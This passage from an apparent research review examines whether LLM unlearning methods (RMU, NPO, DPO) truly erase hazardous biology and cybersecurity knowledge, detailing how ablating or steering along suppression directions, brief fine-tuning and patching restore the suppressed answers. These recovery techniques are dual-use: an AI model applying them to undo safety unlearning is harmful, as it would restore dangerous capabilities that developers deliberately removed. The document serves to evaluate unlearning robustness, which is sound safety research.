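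They then estimated the suppression direction, which they called the "junk" direction, as the difference between the mean activations of the two models. The public model had unlearned biology and cybersecurity with a separate target vector for each, so they extracted one direction per domain and ablated both together throughout the network.

The ablated model wrote coherent text again, and its activations moved back towards the original model's, but it did not always recover the answer. On one biology question, the original model gave a specific answer, the RMU model printed "The" followed by a string of line breaks, and the ablated model wrote a fluent sentence claiming that no such answer was known.

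WMDP accuracy is a better measure of how much knowledge returned. Ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy gap between the unlearned and original models in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. If the accuracies Li and colleagues reported for Zephyr apply here, biology accuracy rose from about 31% to about 54%, compared with 64% in the original model.

Most of the knowledge behind the lost biology accuracy was therefore still in the model. The recovery also shows that training had succeeded only approximately, whereas Dang and colleagues assume complete success. All information about a question reaches the later layers through the residual stream, so if the remainder ε had been pure noise, removing u would have left only noise and accuracy would have stayed at chance. In terms of the split loss, training had done much more to add u than to shrink b.

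The result is also a reason to distrust Li and colleagues' linear probes, which read activations that the push had already disrupted. Rerunning the probes on the ablated model would be a fairer test.

### A shallow part and a deep part

The note concludes that RMU works at two levels. It calls the recovered share of the gap shallow unlearning, meaning that the model floods the residual stream and the knowledge comes back when the flood is removed. It calls the rest deep unlearning, because that knowledge remains inaccessible even then.

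Their hypothesis about the deep part starts from a detail of the RMU code, which trains only the output vectors of MLP neurons (the value vectors, in Lee and colleagues' terms) and leaves unchanged the key vectors that determine when a neuron is active. A neuron that responded to virology before training should therefore still respond to it, but its output now points towards the junk direction. If that neuron used to contribute something the model needed to answer virology questions, the contribution is gone and ablation cannot restore it.

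The hypothesis also requires training to have changed the part of a neuron's output vector at right angles to u. If training had only added a multiple of u, ablation would remove the addition and leave the old vector almost intact, so the neuron's contribution would not disappear. The second term of the forget loss gives a reason to expect this change, because it rewards cancelling everything in the activation except u. But the size of the effect has to be measured, and the paper's preliminary checks of the hypothesis were inconclusive.

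The "deep" share is inferred from what one ablation failed to recover, and a recovery can fail for reasons other than lost knowledge. The estimated direction may be slightly off. The layers after layer 8 may also turn the push into disturbances along other directions, which ablating u doesn't remove. Łucki and colleagues later recovered practically the whole gap on an RMU model by ablating a different direction at every layer, which suggests that much of the deep share was still suppression. It is safer to treat the shallow share as a minimum for what the model retains, because the deep share may overstate what it lost.

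### The replication on Gemma-2-2B

The Zephyr experiment did not include a random direction as a control. *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) repeated the experiment with this control on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. The work is an undergraduate thesis written up on its author's website. It covers only one model and has not been peer reviewed.

The thesis chooses the direction more carefully. For each layer and each of the last five tokens of a prompt, duahaulaplanh computed the difference in means between the RMU model and the original. The selection among these candidates was much like the refusal study's, but with incoherent output in place of refusals. A linear probe scored the incoherence. The probe was fairly weak. It was trained on labels from another language model, and about four fifths of its training examples counted as incoherent because Gemma-2-2B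 often fails to answer properly even without unlearning. The final accuracies do not depend on the probe's scores, though a better probe might have led to a better direction.

The chosen vector averages the biology and cybersecurity directions. The thesis gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| After RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
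| Shared direction removed | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| Random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| Biology direction removed | 50.4 | 29.5 | 47.3 |
| Cybersecurity direction removed | 48.4 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| Direction from general harmful requests removed | 34.5 | 28.9 | 46.0 |

Removing the shared direction recovered a reported 74.2% of the gap in biology and 65.8% in cybersecurity. (The accuracies in the table imply about 75% and 66%.) Removing a random direction at right angles to it recovered almost nothing. This control rules out ablation as such as the cause of the higher score, but it isn't demanding. In a space of about 2,300 dimensions, a random direction carries a tiny fraction of an activation, so removing it hardly changes the model. Removing another direction along which activations are large would have been a harder test.

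The biology result closely matches the one on Zephyr. The cybersecurity result is much less certain, because the model lost only about 8 percentage points of accuracy on those questions. With 1,987 questions, the sampling error in accuracy is about one point, which is equivalent to about 13 points of gap recovered.

MMLU fell by more than 6 points under RMU, and removing the shared direction restored about 4 of them. The push along this direction therefore affects general questions too, at least in this model. Some of the loss presumably comes from MMLU's questions on virology and computer security, but the thesis does not break the score down by subject.

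The biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh takes as a sign that the model relies on one shared mechanism for both topics. The way RMU draws its target vector u offers a simpler explanation. According to Dang and colleagues, each entry of u comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Because all the entries are positive, any two such vectors point in broadly the same direction. For long vectors, the expected cosine is the mean product of two independent entries, 1/4, divided by the mean square of one entry, 1/3, which gives 0.75. If the thesis used a separate vector for each topic, most of the observed similarity existed before training. If it used one vector for both, the similarity is even less surprising.

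### What sets off the push

To add u on forget-set text but not on Wikipedia text, the model needs a way to tell the two apart. The thesis investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label the features by the kind of text that activates them. For an earlier layer, duahaulaplanh calculated which small changes to the residual stream would most increase the later projection onto the suppression direction, then looked for the dictionary features closest to those changes.

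In the original Gemma, the closest features concerned syntax, programming and statistical language. In the RMU model, they included features for words about infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. The thesis concludes that RMU builds the suppression direction out of the model's existing features for the topic the model is meant to forget.

*Building* may be too strong a word, since the loss fixes the direction in advance and the model has to learn only when to apply it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a successor to RMU, describes the perturbations of existing methods as "feature-agnostic". That description is compatible with the finding on Gemma if the features are the trigger and the random vector is the response. The RMU code for Zephyr leaves the neurons' key vectors unchanged, which also makes existing topic features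 the obvious trigger.

The causal evidence for the role of particular features is weak. After removing the shared direction, duahaulaplanh also removed a feature for medical conditions that was still active. Biology accuracy rose by 1.1 points, which is within sampling error, and cybersecurity accuracy rose by 1.6 points, although the feature has no evident connection with computers. A more direct test would be to remove the infectious-disease feature from the RMU model before any other ablation, which should weaken the push if that feature triggers it.

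### How far this resembles refusal

RMU and refusal are broadly similar. In both, the model detects something about the prompt, a vector enters the residual stream, and the model stops answering normally. Ablating the vector restores normal answers. Both are gates, in the sense used above for training losses, but they are less alike in what they respond to and what happens after they open.

Refusal responds mainly to harmfulness, but the forget loss targets a subject, so even an innocent question about virology can set off RMU, as the large drop in Zephyr's MMLU virology score suggests. The thesis offers some further evidence from one of its candidate directions, the difference between the RMU model and the original on general harmful requests from three public collections. Removing that direction recovered only about 27% of the gap in either domain, and adding it to the original model caused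 little incoherence. If RMU responded to harmfulness in general, these requests should have produced nearly the same direction as the WMDP questions. Some of the 27% may come from requests about hacking or weapons.

RMU and refusal differ more plainly in their outputs. A chat model that refuses writes a grammatical reply that fits the request, because its later layers have learned to turn the refusal direction into such replies. RMU doesn't train the later layers to use u. It works by overwhelming the rest of the activation, so a random vector works as well as a meaningful one, whereas refusal depends on a particular direction. Gemma-2-2B's output after RMU was less broken than Zephyr's, but no closer to refusal. On one question it produced a numbered list that alternated between an answer and its opposite. In a separate informal test on the RMU version of Zephyr, adding a refusal vector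 produced blank output, so RMU may disrupt refusing as well as answering.

The Gemma experiment also used a base model, which its developers had not trained to follow instructions or to refuse. RMU still produced a suppression direction, and removing it recovered most of the biology gap. RMU's effect in that model therefore cannot depend on a refusal mechanism left by safety training. A chat model does have such a mechanism, and RMU might make some use of it. Researchers have since examined this possibility in an RMU-trained Llama-3-8B.

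## Ablation in models trained by preference methods

Unlike RMU's loss, the NPO and DPO losses do not specify a common shift in the residual stream. If ablation also restores forgotten answers in models trained with NPO or DPO, training must have produced such a shift anyway. Łucki and colleagues ran this test on three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, made with RMU, NPO and DPO.

### Training the three models

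They used the public RMU model and trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, with separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. NPO alone quickly ruined the model in pilot runs, so they added a retain term that used equal parts retain-set questions and general conversations. Both models were trained on the same hazardous questions, but only the DPO training data included examples of refusing them.

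The training questions had the same layout as WMDP, and the rejected reply opened with the letter of the correct option. Both losses therefore acted directly on the tokens that the benchmark compares. Both models scored slightly above 25%, whereas a model that had learned to avoid the correct letter would score below that. They seem to have stopped distinguishing the correct letter from the others.

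Half the training examples used Zephyr's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Łucki and colleagues mixed the formats because an early DPO model, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% on biology questions with the template and 46.8% without it. The questions and weights were the same in both tests, so the model still had much of the knowledge, and the suppression depended partly on formatting.

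### Removing a direction at every layer

Łucki and colleagues took the difference in means between the original and the unlearned model at each of Zephyr's 32 layers, using the hazardous training questions. While the model answered the WMDP questions, they removed each direction from the output of its own layer. The original model scored 64.4% on biology and 58.1% on MMLU. The accuracies of the unlearned models, in percent, were:

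| | Biology before ablation | Biology after | Gap recovered | MMLU before ablation | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 45.1 | 45 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 50.7 | 62 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

Ablation restored answers in all three models. The recovery for RMU exceeds 100% only because the ablated model scored 0.3 points above the original, well within sampling error. For NPO and DPO the recovery was partial, and ablation also lowered MMLU by 6.5 points in the NPO model and 3 points in the DPO model. Results with the chat template were similar, with ablation recovering about 98% of the gap for RMU, 48% for NPO and 65% for DPO.

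These figures come from the main table. In the appendix, Łucki and colleagues repeat the experiment and get nearly identical biology results for RMU (64.9%) and NPO (45.7%), but 56.1% for DPO, which would be 77% of the gap. They do not explain the DPO discrepancy. It is almost as large as the difference between NPO and DPO in the main table, so the exact size of that difference deserves little weight.

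The experiment has no control in which unrelated directions are removed. Removing such directions would be unlikely to raise biology accuracy by as much as 16 or 23 points, so a control is hardly needed to explain those gains. It would help explain the MMLU losses, which might result from removing any 32 directions along which the activations are large.

### One layer or many

Łucki and colleagues also tried ablation at single layers (0, 7, 15, 23 and 31) to see how much depends on particular layers. For RMU, ablation at layer 7 alone raised biology accuracy to 56.7%, closing about 78% of the gap, and ablation at layers 5 to 7, which RMU trains, closed all of it. For NPO and DPO, layer 15 worked best, but accuracy there reached at most 38%, closing only about a quarter of the gap.

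The result therefore doesn't establish how many different directions, from one to 32, hide the knowledge in NPO and DPO models. After an ablation at one layer, later layers can write the same direction back, which is why Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction everywhere. Łucki and colleagues did not try one vector at all layers for NPO or DPO, and they do not report how similar the 32 directions are. If the directions are nearly parallel, removing one or two vectors throughout the model might work almost as well. For RMU, removing one direction throughout reached 54.2%, compared with 64.7% for removing a separate direction at each layer.

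They also tried removing the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. They computed it from the activations of the original and unlearned models together, so it would roughly match the difference in means if unlearning were the main source of variation. For RMU, removing it raised accuracy to 53.7% with the chat template but only 34.1% without. For NPO and DPO, removing it did not significantly improve biology accuracy, and MMLU fell by about 10 points. The shift in these models is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between tokens, and the first component probably captures something the models need for other tasks.

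### Directions found in the unlearned model alone

The difference in means between two models requires a copy of the original. Łucki and colleagues also computed directions from the unlearned model alone, by subtracting its mean activation on harmless text from its mean activation on the hazardous questions. As harmless text they used either Wikipedia articles or MMLU validation questions. Biology accuracy after ablation, in percent, was:

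| Source of the directions | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and unlearned model (appendix figures) | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Hazardous questions and Wikipedia | 52.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
| Hazardous questions and MMLU | 54.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 |

All of these directions restored a good part of the lost accuracy. With the Wikipedia directions, NPO recovered slightly more than DPO, so even the ranking of the two methods depends on how one computes the directions.

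Like the procedure for refusal, this one compares two sets of prompts in one model. However, hazardous biology questions differ from Wikipedia articles in subject, layout and much else, and most of these differences existed before unlearning. Removing a direction found this way may restore answers by removing the information that later layers use to detect the forgotten subject and suppress the answer. The experiment shows that the knowledge is recoverable without the original model, but it doesn't show that unlearning added the directions.

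### The collapse on cybersecurity

Ablation worked almost as well for RMU on cybersecurity as on biology, raising accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% in the original model. In the DPO model, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.9%. Ablation broke the NPO model, lowering its cybersecurity accuracy from 32.7% to 23.4% and its MMLU accuracy from 55.2% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing.

The collapse is not evidence that cybersecurity knowledge was removed, because a model that can no longer answer general questions would fail cybersecurity questions either way. The collapse also depended on the setting. When Łucki and colleagues removed only the first principal component at layer 15, cybersecurity accuracy rose to 35.0% and MMLU stayed at 55.4%. There was no collapse with the chat template either. The NPO model's cybersecurity accuracy went from 31.1% to 34.1%, and MMLU barely moved.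 But NPO had lowered accuracy on these questions by only about 10 points, and the sampling error is about one point, so recoveries of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence.

### Fine-tuning and the logit lens

Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned models on small samples. Because fine-tuning could teach a model new facts, they included runs on the retain set, which covers general biology and does not overlap with the hazardous material. The samples were text passages for RMU and multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO. Ten samples brought biology accuracy back to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, and lowered MMLU scores by less than 2 points. With 1,000 samples, all three models recovered fully.

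For NPO, ten questions raised accuracy by 23 points, or about 300 more correct answers on WMDP. Ten questions could hardly have taught the model that many answers, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights already. Ablation reached only 45.1%, so it failed to bring out some of that knowledge.

The logit lens converts an activation from partway through the network directly into token probabilities, as if it were the final activation. In the original Zephyr, the correct letter becomes readable at layer 19. In the DPO model, the best layer gave 48.2% accuracy (the study's running text gives 56%), while the model's actual output scored 27.9%. So on many questions the correct answer appears in the residual stream and later layers override it. The best layer gave 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU.

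Łucki and colleagues conclude that the two unlearning methods remove knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than DPO. RMU removes the most of the three, yet ablation restored all the accuracy the model had lost, so knowledge removed from the stream can still remain in the model.

Like ablation, deleting the roughly 2% of weights chosen for their effect on the hazardous questions raised accuracy on those questions, to 40.4% for the NPO model and 50.4% for the DPO model. The DPO model's MMLU accuracy didn't fall with this method, so its recovery doesn't depend on the damage that ablation causes. Specially optimized prompts also recovered part of the lost accuracy in all three models.

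### Does NPO remove more than trained refusal?

The NPO model recovered less than the DPO model under most of these interventions. Łucki and colleagues take this as "signs of deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent, from which NPO derives, may be a promising way to remove knowledge from the weights. They add that their version of NPO damages general abilities too much.

That damage offers another explanation, because the ablated NPO model may fail biology questions for the same reason that it fails other questions. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Guessing gives 25% on both tests, so only the points above 25 reflect knowledge. The original model has 33.1 such points on MMLU, and the ablated NPO model has 20.6, or 62% as many. If unlearning and ablation together had hurt biology in the same proportion, without erasing biology facts in particular, the ablated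 model would keep 62% of the original's 39.4 points in biology and score 49.5%. It scored 45.1%. The same calculation predicts 50.8% for the DPO model, which scored 50.7%.

On this assumption, general damage accounts for the whole shortfall in the DPO model and most of it in the NPO model. Deeper removal by NPO could explain the remaining 4 points or so, an eighth of the original gap. The assumption may be wrong. Damage need not spread evenly across subjects, and some of the MMLU loss may be suppression of nearby subjects that ablation failed to undo. Still, the ablation scores alone are poor evidence that NPO erased more.

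Ablation harms these models but not the RMU model, possibly because their directions arise differently. RMU pushes along a random vector that the original model used little. The directions in NPO and DPO models are learned from real text and may overlap with directions the model already used. If so, ablation removes what the original model represented along them, as well as the shift added by unlearning. Resetting the projection to its average in the original model would be a gentler intervention.

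Unequal training also weakens the comparison between NPO and DPO. The learning rate for biology was ten times higher for NPO than for DPO, and NPO went through the data three times, compared with two for DPO. NPO's constant β was 0.05. At this value, the weight that NPO's formula gives an answer is still 18% of its initial value after the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰. NPO may therefore have resisted recovery because Łucki and colleagues trained it harder, and a DPO model trained as hard might have resisted too.

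### Damage in other NPO models

Other experiments confirm that NPO often damages more than its target. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used GPT-5.2 to help write 100 harmless biology questions close in subject to the hazardous ones. After NPO, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them fell from 98% to 26%, and Llama-3-8B's from 100% to 36%. MMLU scores fell by 16 points for Zephyr and 11 for Llama. No human expert checked the questions, but the models' near-perfect scores before unlearning suggest that most of the answers are correct.

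Such broad losses are more consistent with damage to the model than with precise removal of hazardous facts. But they don't show whether NPO erased the neighbouring knowledge or blocked it, and NPO doesn't always cause the largest losses. After RMU, Zephyr still scored 47% on the same questions, but Llama-3-8B fell to 26% and lost 20 points on MMLU.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports a similar drop in MMLU after NPO, from 58.5% to 43.7%, but a drop of only one point after RMU. According to *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), NPO also changes a model's writing more than RMU does, even when the model still picks the right answer to an unrelated question. Its examples from Yi-34B and Zephyr-7B include stray token sequences and formatting errors. *ReLearn* (2025) traces some of this disruption to next-token probabilities. In a Gemma model that had given one answer a high probability, NPO spread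 the probability over random tokens.

### A trigger in NPO and DPO models

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) explains preference-based unlearning without appealing to refusal. It compares this unlearning to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular input sets off. In this account, words from the forget set become triggers that disturb the model's activations, but the knowledge remains in the model.

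They tested the trigger on questions unrelated to the forget set by taking ordinary MMLU questions and replacing one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. This change should not make a question harder for a competent model. Compared with the original Zephyr, however, accuracy fell by an average of 43% in six models trained with NPO, DPO or a simplified NPO, and by 23% in three models trained with RMU or its variants. General damage probably explains little of the drop for the two NPO models, because they stayed within about 4 points of the original on eight other benchmarks. Those benchmark results also suggest that a better retain term can avoid much of the damage seen elsewhere.

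The result is good evidence for a gate in NPO and DPO models, since the inserted term contributes nothing to the correct answer, but it is weaker evidence about what passes through the gate. Dang and colleagues argue that preference training has "noise-like effects" on activations. They show that adding small random noise to an activation raises the expected loss on an answer. Because preference training also raises that loss, they infer that it can be viewed as adding noise. But a consistent shift, a refusal or real erasure would raise the loss too, so the algebra doesn't single out noise, though they also report an empirical check.

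Łucki and colleagues' ablation results are hard to explain by noise alone. Noise that averages to zero over many questions would disappear from a difference in means, so removing that direction would restore nothing. Ablation recovered 45% and 62% of the gap, so training must also have produced a consistent shift. Noise could still account for some of the accuracy that did not return. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also supports a shift, reporting that steering restored answers in Gemma2-9B models trained with NPO and with gradient ascent.

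### How deep the forgetting goes on TOFU

TOFU's never-trained model allows a more direct comparison of NPO with trained abstention. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used it to build a depth score for unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They run a forget-set question and its answer through the unlearned model and take the activations at one layer, at the positions that predict the answer's key words. They then paste these activations into the model that learned about all the authors and measure how far the log probability of those words drops. The never-trained model supplies the drop to expect when the knowledge is absent:

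erasure ratio = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the never-trained model's activations

The score is the average of this ratio over layers, after limiting it to between 0 and 1, with more weight on layers where the never-trained model causes a larger drop. A score of 0 means the original model can still read the answer from the activations as well as before. A score of 1 means it does no better than with activations from the never-trained model.

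The comparison uses the training settings that gave each method the best balance of forgetting, privacy and general ability. NPO scored 0.619 and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred reply scored 0.686, so in this setting NPO went no deeper than trained abstention. Simple fine-tuning on "I don't know" scored only 0.251. NPO and DPO both train directly against the true answer, while simple fine-tuning does not. Depth therefore seems to come from training against the true answer, and teaching the model to abstain at the same time did not make the result shallower.

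Training strength mattered more than the choice between NPO and DPO. When Lee and colleagues reselected the NPO settings with the depth score included, they chose a learning rate two and a half times higher, and the score rose by 0.199 to about 0.82. This increase is three times the difference between NPO and DPO. The higher learning rate in Łucki and colleagues' NPO model is therefore a plausible reason for its resistance to recovery.

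A gate can look like erasure in the depth score, because the pasted activations carry any suppression direction and the receiving model may react to it. RMU scored 0.667 on this test, although in Zephyr its effect on biology was entirely reversible. A low score is therefore good evidence that knowledge remains, but a high score is less conclusive evidence that it was erased.

The study also found a case where the logit lens missed knowledge that patching could recover. For one answer in a DPO model, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 and patching gave 0.21. The logit lens applies the same conversion to every activation, so it can fail when unlearning changes how a layer represents the answer. The remaining layers of the original model could still use the changed activation.

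### The comparison with refusal

None of these measurements compares the suppression directions with safety refusal. Łucki and colleagues call their vectors refusal directions, but they did not compute a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the original Zephyr, measure its similarity to the 32 vectors, or remove it from the unlearned models.

An overlap with refusal would be plausible for DPO, because its 80 preferred replies include "That is unethical, and I cannot help with it." Others only say the model is unable to answer, such as "As a language model, I'm not equipped to answer that." Training could have used an existing mechanism for refusing or for admitting ignorance, or built a new one. NPO's forget loss contained no such replies, yet ablation still recovered 45% of NPO's gap. A suppression shift can therefore arise without any training to refuse the forgotten questions.

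The DPO model that had unlearned only biology scored 33.5% on the cybersecurity questions, almost the same as the DPO model that had unlearned cybersecurity (33.7%). The NPO model that had unlearned biology scored 36.9%. Cybersecurity has little in common with biology except that both sets of questions concern dangerous knowledge, so the DPO model may have learned to respond to dangerous topics in general, as a refusing model does.

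General damage explains part of this spillover, since the biology DPO model also lost about 9 points on MMLU. It kept 73% of the original model's score above chance on MMLU but only 48% on cybersecurity. This gap could also come from general damage, because the cybersecurity questions are technical and a damaged model may fail them sooner than easier ones. Harmless computing questions of similar difficulty would help distinguish general damage from a gate that responds to danger, since such a gate should not affect the answers to them.

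## Restoring answers by adding a steering vector

Łucki and colleagues restored answers to hazardous biology questions by removing directions computed from other hazardous biology questions. This leaves open whether DPO and NPO block each set of facts separately or make one general change that affects whatever is in the forget set. A test would be to compute a vector on some facts and apply it to a model that has forgotten different ones. If the answers return, both rounds of unlearning must have made a similar change. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, removing the cybersecurity direction also restored most of the lost biology accuracy, but that model was unlearned with RMU, whose loss prescribes the shift, unlike those of DPO and NPO.

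Steering suits this test better than ablation because it can subtract only what unlearning added along a direction. But it can also add something new to an activation, so the experiment has to rule out that the vector itself supplies the answers.

### A vector made from other authors

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues ran this test in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (ICML 2026). They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. German shares an alphabet and a language family with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about all 200 authors, usually in one language at a time, and then made the models forget two of those authors (1%), who account for 40 questions.

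Their main unlearning method was DPO, with preferred replies drawn from a pool of 100 ways of not answering, such as "I'm not certain about that" and "I haven't learned about that topic." A retain term penalized changes on ten retain-set questions for every forget-set question. They repeated the main experiments with gradient ascent and with an unusual version of NPO. In this version, q in the NPO formula given earlier is the answer's probability in the model from before it learned about any of the authors, so the weight on an answer drops below 1 only when the answer becomes less probable than it was in that earlier model.

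An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, scored the replies. Let E be the average of two probabilities, that the true answer follows from the reply and that the reply follows from the true answer. Let C be the probability that they contradict each other and N the probability that they do neither. Then

score = E × (1 − C) × (1 − N)

"I'm not sure" neither implies nor contradicts a fact about an author, so N is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. Human annotators agreed with the entailment model on 89% of a sample from all five languages. In the three languages where Xiang and colleagues compared the entailment model with word overlap, TOFU's usual measure, annotators agreed with word overlap on only 62% to 68% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, a Qwen model that had learned about the authors in English scored 93 on the English forget-set questions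 before unlearning and about 3 afterwards.

To compute the steering vector, they made an auxiliary model rather than using this unlearned model. They started from the same fine-tuned model and made it forget different authors, picked from the retain set. They ran English questions about those authors through the fine-tuned model and the auxiliary model. At each layer, they scaled the last token's activation to length one in both models, subtracted the fine-tuned model's activation from the auxiliary model's, averaged the differences over the questions, and scaled the result to length one. This gives one vector g per layer, which points from knowing the answers towards having unlearned them.

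They then returned to the first unlearned model and asked it about the two authors it had forgotten. For every token it generated, they changed the activation a at the last position:

a' = a − α||a||g

They did this over three successive layers in Qwen and seven in Gemma. For Qwen, α was 0.5 for English and Chinese questions and 0.8 for the other languages. For Gemma, it ranged from 0.8 to 1.2. These values are large. If the projection of an activation onto g is 0.2 times the activation's length, ablation subtracts that much, while steering with α = 0.5 leaves a projection of −0.3 times the length. Some of the recovery may therefore come from pushing the model past its original state, so the recovery does not measure how large the shift from unlearning was.

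### How much came back

Xiang and colleagues report that steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Steering worked best in Qwen's middle and later layers. The vectors came only from English questions, but they also restored some of the forgotten answers in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese.

The same procedure worked with a vector from Chinese questions, and with models that had unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO. The best recovery scores in these experiments, in percent, were:

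| Language of the questions | Qwen, DPO, vector from Chinese | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.2 | 55.8 | 69.0 |
| Chinese | 49.9 | 80.6 | 63.3 |
| German | 41.7 | 41.6 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 38.2 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Turkish | 56.2 | 52.1 | 51.5 |

The Chinese steering vector was better at restoring answers to English questions than to Chinese ones, so it does not depend on Chinese wording.

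As a control, they replaced each g with a random vector of the same length and subtracted it with the same α. Unlike removing a random direction, this changes the activation as much as the real intervention does. Subtracting the random vectors also raised the scores a little, perhaps because a large random change partly overwhelms the suppression, but the gains were much smaller and less consistent.

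The recovery figures are upper limits. Xiang and colleagues wanted to know the most that somebody could extract, so they chose the strength and the number of layers by their effect on the forget set itself, and used the best starting layer. With only 40 questions, a score near 50 has a sampling error of up to 8 points, so the best of many settings will look better than it is, and small differences between languages mean little.

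In Gemma, steering recovered roughly 90% after DPO, but only about 60% on average after gradient ascent or NPO. DPO was also more reversible than NPO in the ablation experiment on Zephyr. Unequal training strength may again explain the difference.

### Could the vector supply the missing facts?

As with ablation, one vector per layer can't hold the answers to many different questions, and here the vectors also come from questions about other authors. Xiang and colleagues used the forget set, which contains the forgotten facts, only to tune the procedure. Even a search over 30 starting layers and 10 strengths would choose one of 300 settings, which is about 8 bits of information, far too little for 40 biographical answers.

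A more serious worry is that subtracting g may simply stop the model from saying "I don't know", and a model that has to answer will sometimes be right by luck. The study's figures suggest that luck contributes little. Before any unlearning, a Qwen model that had learned about the authors only in Chinese scored only 8 on the English questions, and the corresponding Gemma model scored only 14, even though neither declined to answer. Steering TOFU's never-trained model would measure the guesswork directly, and one could then subtract it from the recovery.

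The answers must therefore come from the unlearned model's own weights, and unlearning one pair of authors must change the model in much the same way as unlearning another. It is still uncertain how general this change is. The questions about the TOFU authors are all of the same kind, and the models learned about these authors in the same short round of fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues point out that facts from a model's original training may respond differently to unlearning.

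Learned abstention could also explain the DPO result. Both rounds of DPO training used the same pool of evasive replies, so g may be little more than a direction for saying "I don't know", and subtracting it makes the model answer. But learned abstention cannot fully explain unlearning in general, because steering also worked after gradient ascent and NPO, whose training data contain no such replies.

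### Which layers change

Xiang and colleagues also compared the activations for the same question before and after unlearning. Their cosine similarity stayed very high over roughly the first two thirds of Qwen's layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese, then fell sharply in the later layers. Until the late layers, the activations for a question and its translation stayed as close to each other after unlearning as before.

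They combine this with an experiment in which a Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored only 11 on German questions. Adding an instruction to answer in English raised its score by 61 points. So the model could find the fact from a German question and failed mainly at putting it into German. They think the early and middle layers look up the fact in a form shared between languages, the late layers turn it into words, and unlearning interferes mostly with the late layers.

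The changes in activations are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. For question i, Xiang and colleagues split the change at each layer into two parts:

change for question i = common shift + remainder for question i

For most languages, the common shift had about the same size at every depth, while the remainder grew in the late layers. The sharp late change is therefore mostly the part that differs between questions, which a single vector per layer cannot cancel. A small early shift could also set off the large late one. Xiang and colleagues warn that a high cosine does not prove that the model is still retrieving the fact.

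Their further argument compares the unlearned model with the wrong model. They expect the activations after successful unlearning to resemble those of the base model, which had never seen any TOFU author, and find that the activations do not. But TOFU's never-trained model, which knows the other 198 authors, would also differ from the base model. Only a comparison with the never-trained model could show whether the unlearned activations are unusual.

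The trigger for the suppression seems more specific than the suppression itself. The model that had learned in English lost 90 points on English questions after unlearning the two authors through English questions, but only 7 points, with a margin of error of 9, after unlearning them through Chinese questions. Training on Chinese questions evidently taught the model to suppress answers when asked in Chinese, and much less when asked in English. Unlearning sometimes transferred between languages much more strongly, though. A model that had learned in Turkish lost 55 of its 99 points on Turkish questions after unlearning in English, a language in which it had scored only 11.

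Patching, the technique behind Lee and colleagues' depth score, locates a change more directly. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used patching on Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B after unlearning with DPO or gradient difference. Working in the opposite direction from Lee and colleagues, they restored activations or the parameters of particular components in the unlearned model and measured how much of the forgotten output this recovered. Patching helps to identify the components responsible for the suppression. It is weaker evidence that the unlearned model still has a fact than steering with a vector computed from data about other authors, because an activation copied from the original model on the same question may already contain the answer.

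### Steering with the unlearned model alone

The vectors described so far require a copy of the model from before unlearning. An earlier method works without one. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, compared the unlearned model's activation on a question with its activations on anonymized versions, in which other names replace those from the forgotten subject:

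s = activation on the question − average activation on the anonymized versions

The two kinds of question have the same grammar and topic, so s should represent whatever the model still associates with the original names. They multiplied s by 2 and added it just before the final layer, only while the model generated the first token of its reply.

They tried this on a version of Llama-2-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. For each of 62 questions, they drew 2,000 short replies and rated each reply by how common its most frequent word was among all the replies. They then computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC rose from 0.75 without steering to 0.92 with it, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary Llama 2. With steering, someone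 who did not know the answer could usually find it by picking the most common word.

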